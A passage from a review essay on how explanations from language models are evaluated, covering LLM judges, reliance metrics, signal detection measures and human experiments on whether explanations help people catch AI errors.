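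Evaluators need to check whether each step in an explanation follows from the ones before it and whether the last step leads to the answer. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) measures how well a model can do this by the share of steps it labels correctly and how often it finds the first error.

Checking the steps matters even when the answer is right. The model that attributed clogged arteries to low cholesterol could still have been right about the heart disease. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and classed the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers as flawed. Larger models do better, but their accuracy may not reveal differences in reasoning. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), GPT-5.2 spotted about 96% of false definitions whether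 or not it used its reasoning mode, but its justifications, almost always correct in that mode, were sometimes wrong when the mode was off.

LLM judges often overlook bad reasoning when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to maths problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, deleted a fact from the question, or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions. Each could solve at least 94% of the original problems, but GPT 5 recognised only 51.6% of the damaged solutions as flawed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%. The 195 human participants recognised 74.5%, although they graded solutions only to easier problems.

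Some of these flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to the damaged solution, which used a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify the answer of 20 trucks. A lenient teacher might have done the same, because the solution did include the fact that 20 and its double add up to 60. People were also close to chance at noticing a missing step.

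Researchers found better evidence of bias by changing the internals of judge models. When they replaced the internal signals for the correct final answer with those for a wrong one, many verdicts flipped, which showed that the answer was influencing the judges' assessment of the reasoning.

### Rubrics and how well judges agree with people

Clarity and coherence are harder to measure by counting, so researchers use rubrics, which list criteria with a scale for each. People can apply a rubric, but LLM judges are faster and cheaper.

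The wording of the criteria makes a large difference. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States but has assets above the $100,000 limit and already owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma 4 12B explained the rejection by citing only the assets. That explanation is true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be rejected again.

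Three LLM judges rated explanations of decisions where several rules could each justify the rejection. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, so the ratings did little to distinguish helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. Arunkumar V also asked the judges whether changing the facts in the explanation would reverse the decision. On this question, the best judge ranked a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one about 97% of the time and the weakest did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

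LLM judges agree closely with people in some settings but less in others. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three judges assessed whether 60 explanations of forecasts were correct, and matched the majority of human evaluators in 92% to 93% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges agreed well with people on whether an explanation gave the cause and suggested what to do. They agreed less on brevity, where the judges passed about 90% of the explanations and people were stricter. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges mostly reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, and that estimate is uncertain because it is based on 30 documents.

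*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found less agreement between LLM judges and people. It studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Forty-eight people and three LLM judges rated explanations from 12 versions of Qwen2.5 for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. For explanations in prose, the highest correlations between a judge and the human ratings were 0.507 for trustworthiness (p = 0.093) and 0.498 for coherence (p = 0.100), neither of which is statistically significant.

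These correlations are based on only 12 averages, one for each version of the model, so a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. The study therefore could not distinguish moderate agreement from none. It shows more clearly that the judges scored the explanations higher than people did. For trustworthiness, people gave an average of 3.1, while the judges' averages were 4.9, 4.6 and 3.6. A team that used one of the first two judges would conclude that its explanations were nearly perfect.

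LLM judges are also a poor way to measure faithfulness. *XAI-Arena* (2026) had LLMs rate how faithful SHAP and similar explanations were. Their ratings had a correlation of only −0.13 with the results of a test that removed the most important features and observed the effect.

Many judges explain their scores, and a developer might use those explanations to check the scores. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tests whether the explanations affect the score. Three open models evaluated summaries and stories by listing the errors they found, describing each one, rating its severity from 1 to 5, and then giving an overall score. The overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.39 to 0.66.

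The researchers then edited the list of errors and had the model score the text again. Raising the severity of the errors by one point changed the overall score in only 13% to 34% of cases. Rewriting the descriptions to match the new severity had more effect. When the researchers added an error that covers the whole text and "completely compromises" its quality, the score for stories still stayed the same more than half the time.

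A judge that can see the text might be right to ignore an invented error, but a developer who reads that a text lost marks for a serious error can't assume that the error lowered the score. The metric TIGERScore avoids this problem by adding up the penalties for the errors it lists, although according to Terentowicz and colleagues its scores agree less well with people's judgments.

### Combining the parts into one score

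*LExT* combines several of these measures with tests of faithfulness. The table shows its five parts and Llama 3 8B's results on QPain, a set of questions about pain treatment.

| Part | What it measures | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Similarity to an expert's explanation, adjusted for shared medical terms, and relevance to the question | 0.543 |
| Consistency | 1 minus the variance in similarity when the prompt is repeated or reworded | 0.984 |
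| Question answering | Share of questions drawn from the explanation that the model says the explanation can answer | 0.214 |
| Counterfactual stability | Whether the answer changes when the prompt contains an opposite explanation | 0.405 |
| Contextual faithfulness | How often the model answers "unknown" after the key words disappear from the question | 0.764 |

Plausibility, P, is the average of the first two parts, or 0.764. Faithfulness, F, is meant to be the average of the other three. The final score is

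LExT = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F)) = 2PF / (P + F)

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does. The published value of F for Llama 3, 0.585, averages only the last two parts and gives a score of 0.66. Including the question-answering part lowers F to 0.461 and the score to 0.57.

Consistency adds little information because it was at least 0.96 for every model, since similarities between 0 and 1 cannot vary much. A model that always wrote the same irrelevant sentence would get a consistency of 1 and therefore a plausibility of at least 0.5. The faithfulness parts can also reward the wrong behaviour. Meditron, a medical model, did well on contextual faithfulness because it tended to answer "unknown" by default.

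A model with very high plausibility (P) but very low faithfulness (F) gets a low harmonic mean. With P at 0.9 and F at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. But the two properties are interchangeable in the formula, so a model with P at 0.8 and F at 0.4 gets the same score as one with the figures reversed. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations implies that the first model is more dangerous.

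The score can rise as explanations become more misleading. If F stays at 0.3 while P goes from 0.6 to 0.9, the score increases from 0.40 to 0.45, although the explanations have only become more convincing. If a developer reports P and F separately, a hospital can see which has changed and set its own minimum for each.

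## Measuring whether an explanation helps a reader judge the answer

An explanation can do well on every score described so far without helping a doctor tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people an AI's answers with and without them, and compare people's decisions with the correct ones. Most measures of this kind are older than LLM explanations, and some of the experiments behind them used highlighted words or example cases instead of prose.

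### Counting what the reader does

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether each of 100 patients has heart disease. For each patient, she writes down her own answer, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision.

| AI's answer | Doctor's first answer | Patients | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer for all 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Switches to the AI's answer for 12 |
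| Wrong | Right | 12 | Switches to the AI's answer for 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer for all 8 |

From these counts, a researcher can calculate at least seven measures of reliance:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI / all decisions | 83/100 = 83% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer / cases where the first answer differed from the AI's | 15/32 = 47% |
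| Agreement with right answers | Right AI answers she ends up with / all right AI answers | 72/80 = 90% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Wrong AI answers she ends up with / all wrong AI answers | 11/20 = 55% |
| Error recovery | Wrong AI answers she replaces with the right one / all wrong AI answers | 9/20 = 45% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer / cases where she was wrong and the AI right | 12/20 = 60% |
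| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers she keeps / cases where she was right and the AI wrong | 9/12 = 75% |

The agreement rate and the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction and switch fraction, don't depend on whether the AI was right. A doctor who accepted all 20 wrong answers and only 63 of the right ones would also have an agreement rate of 83%, but she would be right about 63 patients instead of 81.

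The last two measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) and leave out every case in which the doctor and the AI started with the same answer. The doctor accepted a wrong answer in 11 cases. In eight of them, she had already made the same mistake herself, so the AI misled her only three times. A researcher who saw only her final decisions would count all 11 as overreliance.

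Researchers have not settled on one definition. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the older definition, which counts all 11 cases, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition. Two papers can therefore report different rates of "overreliance" for the same behaviour.

Error recovery and acceptance of wrong answers add up to 100% when there are only two possible answers. With more options they may not, because a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. An experiment that only asks people whether the AI is right can't measure recovery.

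The relative measures also require readers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Many real tools don't work this way, and committing first may change how people treat the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this requirement for some experiments by using a control group without AI. It measures how far the advice shifted people's decisions and divides that by the largest possible shift.

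Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlights seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them much more likely to accept bad advice. Final accuracy alone would hardly have shown this, since it was 53.9% in one group and 56.3% in the other.

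*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports that, in a test of 274 people, participants relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples of similar cases, although these explanations appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

### How reliance determines accuracy

A final decision can be correct in two ways: the reader keeps a right AI answer, or she replaces a wrong one with the right one. Let a be the AI's accuracy, p the reader's agreement with right answers, and r her error recovery. The first kind of correct decision makes up a × p of all cases and the second (1 − a) × r, so

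team accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × r

For the doctor, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.81. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts correct adherence and correct overriding.

The doctor improves on the AI only if the errors she corrects outnumber the right answers she rejects:

(1 − a) × r > a × (1 − p)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a reader who rejects 5% of its right answers has to correct 20% of its errors to be as accurate as the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she has to correct 95% of its errors. As models improve, a reader who sometimes rejects right answers finds it harder to do better than the AI alone.

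The formula also shows how explanations can raise accuracy without helping a reader judge the answers. Suppose an AI answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reader who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts 70% of each. Her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If persuasive explanations make her accept every answer, her accuracy rises to 70%, but she no longer catches any errors.

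Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Prose explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In one of the comparisons, people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the gains as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

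Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two kinds of explanation both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%, again with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With the first, people follow 30% of the AI's answers, all of them right, and override the rest, including every wrong one. With the second, they follow 90% of its answers, including every wrong one. A hospital that needs doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should choose the first, but the two kinds are equal on accuracy alone.

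### Two headlines from one experiment

Palod and colleagues measured acceptance with explanations written by LLMs, using exam problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. There were five conditions with 25 people in each. Everyone saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four of which the AI had answered wrongly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment of whether the AI was right. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

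- the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1;
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini;
- a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct;
- a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and why it might not.

The main outcome for Palod and colleagues was "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It differs from the acceptance rate for wrong answers, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the two acceptance rates.

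| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |

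One-sided explanations led people to accept more of the wrong answers (58.0% instead of 54.2%), but reduced false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, from 47.3% to 43.9%. False trust fell because the number of right answers people accepted rose more than the number of wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with no explanation accepted about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 54 of the 114 they accepted were wrong. With a one-sided explanation, they accepted about 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, so 58 of 132 were wrong.

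By Palod and colleagues' own definition of false trust, every kind of explanation lowered it compared with no explanation, although they write that traces and post-hoc explanations increased it. Their claim fits the other measure better, but on that measure it holds only for the one-sided explanation.

A patient whose doctor has accepted an AI's diagnosis wants to know the false trust, which is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. If a hospital relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, it needs to know how often they accept wrong answers. False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this experiment, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation and 8% with a one-sided one. The level of false trust in an experiment with a 50% error rate is therefore a poor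 guide to the level in a more accurate tool.

### Better judgment or more acceptance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates a reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from her general tendency to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI output. Let H be the share of right answers a reader accepts and F the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then

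d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The value of d′ is 0 when the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The value of c is negative when she tends to accept answers. How readily she should accept them depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do, since accepting a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than rechecking a right one.

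Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their acceptance rates don't support this. The reasoning trace had a slightly higher d′, which measures that ability, than the two-sided explanation, and the same share of correct judgments, 60.4%. Compared with no explanation, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The two explanations differ mainly in c, which measures how readily people accept answers overall. The trace made people readier to accept, while the two-sided explanation left c close to its value with no explanation. If the AI were right nine times out of ten and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation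 would still be better if accepting a wrong answer were harmful enough.

The sample is too small to rank the formats. Each condition produced about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even if the judgments were independent, two conditions would need to differ by about 14 points for the difference to stand out from chance. The judgments weren't independent, because each person made several and half of the problems were the same for everyone. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and the two-sided one lowered it by 7. The increases in acceptance of right answers, about 14 points for the one-sided explanation and 15 for the trace, are better supported but still borderline.

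The effect may also depend on what the reader already knows. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% with a two-sided one. Those who thought they might solve it with more time did better with the two-sided explanation, at 64% compared with 47% without one. These groups are smaller still, but a two-sided explanation could plausibly make a knowledgeable reader doubt a correct judgment. In a published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were mostly mistakes that someone could make on such a problem, like forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who couldn't do the integral would not learn from this list whether the AI had made any of those mistakes.

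### Ratings and behaviour

Asking people whether they trust an AI or find its explanations helpful is easier than measuring their decisions. Raees and Papangelis found subjective ratings in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, alongside behavioural measures. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had already warned in a paper's title that subjective measures "can be misleading" in evaluations of explainable AI.

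Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the reasoning traces. But the one-sided explanations did not describe how R1 reached its answers, because the model that wrote them had not seen that process.

When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. An unconvincing trace may have made participants more cautious. But participants rated each trace after deciding whether the AI was right, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

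Readers' preferences can also differ from their performance. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. All the original reasoning led to correct answers, but the researchers put a single error into some of the texts. Participants had to say whether there was an error and where. The table shows three of the formats. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a text that had none.

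| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Errors correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The most popular format was much worse than the plain trace for finding errors, but it won by only two votes, 13 to 11. The difference in false alarm rates is also smaller than it looks. Each person saw each format once in this task, so the percentages probably represent five false alarms in 26 readings against two in 26. The gap in locating errors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

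Some of the ratings did agree with the measured results. On five-point scales, participants rated the plain trace highest both for how easy it was to understand and for how far they would rely on it. At the end of the study, they most often picked the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although it had only the second-best result for locating them and the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing a format by popular vote than against using ratings in general.

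People may also give an assistant the same rating when its explanation is false. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The AI's responses came in 11 styles, some with no explanation, some with an ordinary one, and some with one that the researchers had told the model to make up. Participants rated their agreement with "I trust this assistant" on a five-point scale. The ratings did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60), and most were near the top. But when participants ranked responses side by side, they placed the ones with made-up explanations lower.

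Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use. But a headline has no correct answer, and nobody in the experiment had to act on one. Sharma and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's real reasons. The experiment shows that trust ratings can fail to reflect a difference that people notice when they compare texts, but not how much people would rely on either kind of explanation.

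Studies that measured both trust and reliance found them related but far from interchangeable. In a fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis, people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One of them said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A company that tried to maximise trust ratings might discourage such checking.

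Trust can also stay about the same while behaviour changes. In the hotel review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighted words and 4.40 with them, but relative AI reliance was nine points higher with them. Confidence can also be a misleading measure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

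The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one of its experiments, people gave higher ratings to an adviser they were readier to follow, including when it was arguing for a wrong answer. They discussed five reasoning questions with the adviser, which for some was GPT-5, and learned the correct answer after each. On the last question, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer, regardless of its record. GPT-5 won people over on that question 90% of the time when it had argued for the right answer on all four earlier questions, compared with 55% when it had been right on only half. People also rated the version with the perfect record as more reliable and more persuasive.

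## What an explanation adds once the reader has the answer

If doctors make better diagnoses with an AI's answer and explanation than they do alone, the answer may account for all of the improvement. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare these doctors with others who see only the answer, or show the same doctors the answer first and then the explanation. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods.

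### Showing the answer first

In the staged experiment, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of nine panels that followed a hidden rule, with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill the gap. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could revise their answer and confidence after each.

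| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy by almost 13 points but left their confidence about the same. The explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. It didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes either. When the AI was wrong, about 34% of the students' answers were right both before and after they read the explanation.

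The explanation was prose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for half the puzzles and a heat map from a network trained on such puzzles for the other half. The figures combine the two. With 27 people, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. The students had already answered twice when the explanation appeared, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Chatbots usually give the answer and the explanation together.

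### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues then ran two experiments in which each person saw one kind of support from the start. In the first, 100 students solved ten puzzles each. In the second, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks readers to analyse short arguments. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of the ten problems.

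| What people saw | Puzzles: accuracy | LSAT: accuracy | LSAT: right answers accepted | LSAT: error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer and expert's explanation | – | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

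On the puzzles, people who saw an LLM explanation scored 32 points higher than people without AI, but only 3.5 points higher than people who saw just the AI's answer. Those with explanations would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer, since the AI was right 60% of the time.

The 20 people who saw an LLM explanation also rarely corrected the AI. Each saw four wrong answers, and together they corrected 13 of the 80 (16.2%). People who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .055).

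On the LSAT, by contrast, LLM explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the answer alone. People accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make them readier to agree. They also did better than the AI alone, which few groups in such experiments manage.

In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded from the puzzles that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant without reliably making them more accurate, which they called the "persuasion paradox". They also wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The revised version is more cautious and is a better reading of the data. It treats the differences between kinds of support on the puzzles as patterns in the sample and concludes that no kind was consistently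 best.

The first version also described ratings of trust and clarity as poor predictors of performance. The staged experiment gives some support for this, since confidence rose but accuracy did not. But in the other two experiments, the type of help that people rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy. This was probabilities for the puzzles and LLM explanations for the LSAT.

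### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Larger experiments with other tasks have mostly found that explanations make people agree with the AI more often, including when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people read profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

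Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but much of the increase came from cases when the AI was wrong. More persuasive wording did not raise reliance further. Reliance seemed to drop with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. The group that saw those explanations also took much longer to decide, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

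Depending on the group, 22% to 31% of participants did better than the AI. The share was lower with the two persuasive kinds of explanation than with a neutral explanation or none, but this difference could be due to chance.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found a similar split in an experiment with 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

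An explanation can sway experienced professionals without improving their decisions. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, 228 evaluators screened entries to an innovation challenge at MIT, some with an LLM's recommendation and some with a written rationale as well. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the recommendation alone improved their decisions. Adding the rationale made evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions. The study counted a decision as correct if it matched the judgment of four human experts, who could be wrong about which project deserved to go forward.

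### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether links to sources work better than explanations. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

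The first two columns of the table show how often people agreed with Theta. The last two show what their accuracy would be if they agreed at the same rates with an AI that was right 50% or 90% of the time.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, AI 50% right | Accuracy, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
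| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without any support, people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. At these rates, links alone are better if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and links with an explanation are better if it is right more often. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way, which they may not do once they notice how accurate it is.

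Only 119 of the 308 people clicked on any links, and when they did, they spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages could make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

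### Contradictions, omissions and a confident tone

A wrong explanation can also contain evidence that the answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. There were only three such questions, though, and something else about them may have made people suspicious.

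In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) deliberately put flaws into explanations. They gave GPT-4V 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had it reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of this reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an essential step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and reported whether it contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system.

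| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw added | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice. Readers can point to a contradiction or check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six current models.

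Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "without doubt", lowered the share of participants who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but did not measurably change their agreement or trust.

Participants who overlooked a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read sound reasoning, while those who noticed one agreed less. Noticing an error may have made people doubt the verdict, or people who already liked the verdict may have stopped looking for errors. Moral questions also have no agreed answer to check the verdict against. The experiment asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so people may notice even fewer errors in ordinary use.

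### When checking is easier than solving

The leading account of when explanations help is about effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A person who receives an AI's answer can solve the problem herself, check the answer, or accept it unchecked.
2. Solving and checking take effort but catch errors. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets errors through.
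3. People weigh the effort against what they gain from being right.
4. An explanation changes their choice only if it makes checking much easier than it would otherwise be.

It follows that explanations should reduce overreliance when a problem is hard to solve and the explanation is easy to check. They should make little difference when the problem is easy, or when the explanation is as hard to follow as the problem is to solve.

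Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help in mazes of any size, probably because following them square by square is hard work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong answer.

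People also accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to put into checking, and that a doctor with a patient at risk may check more carefully than a participant in an online experiment.

Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm it at a glance. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible. A doctor can look up a specific change on an electrocardiogram that an explanation mentions, but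 if the explanation mentions only that the patient's history "suggests" heart disease, she has to make the diagnosis herself.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important for a single decision than whether the explanation lets the reader check the answer. The Ulm sentence would show whether the answer is right even if the model had got that answer from somewhere else.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, so they may have been readier to call an explanation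 verifiable if it had worked.

### How well the account fits

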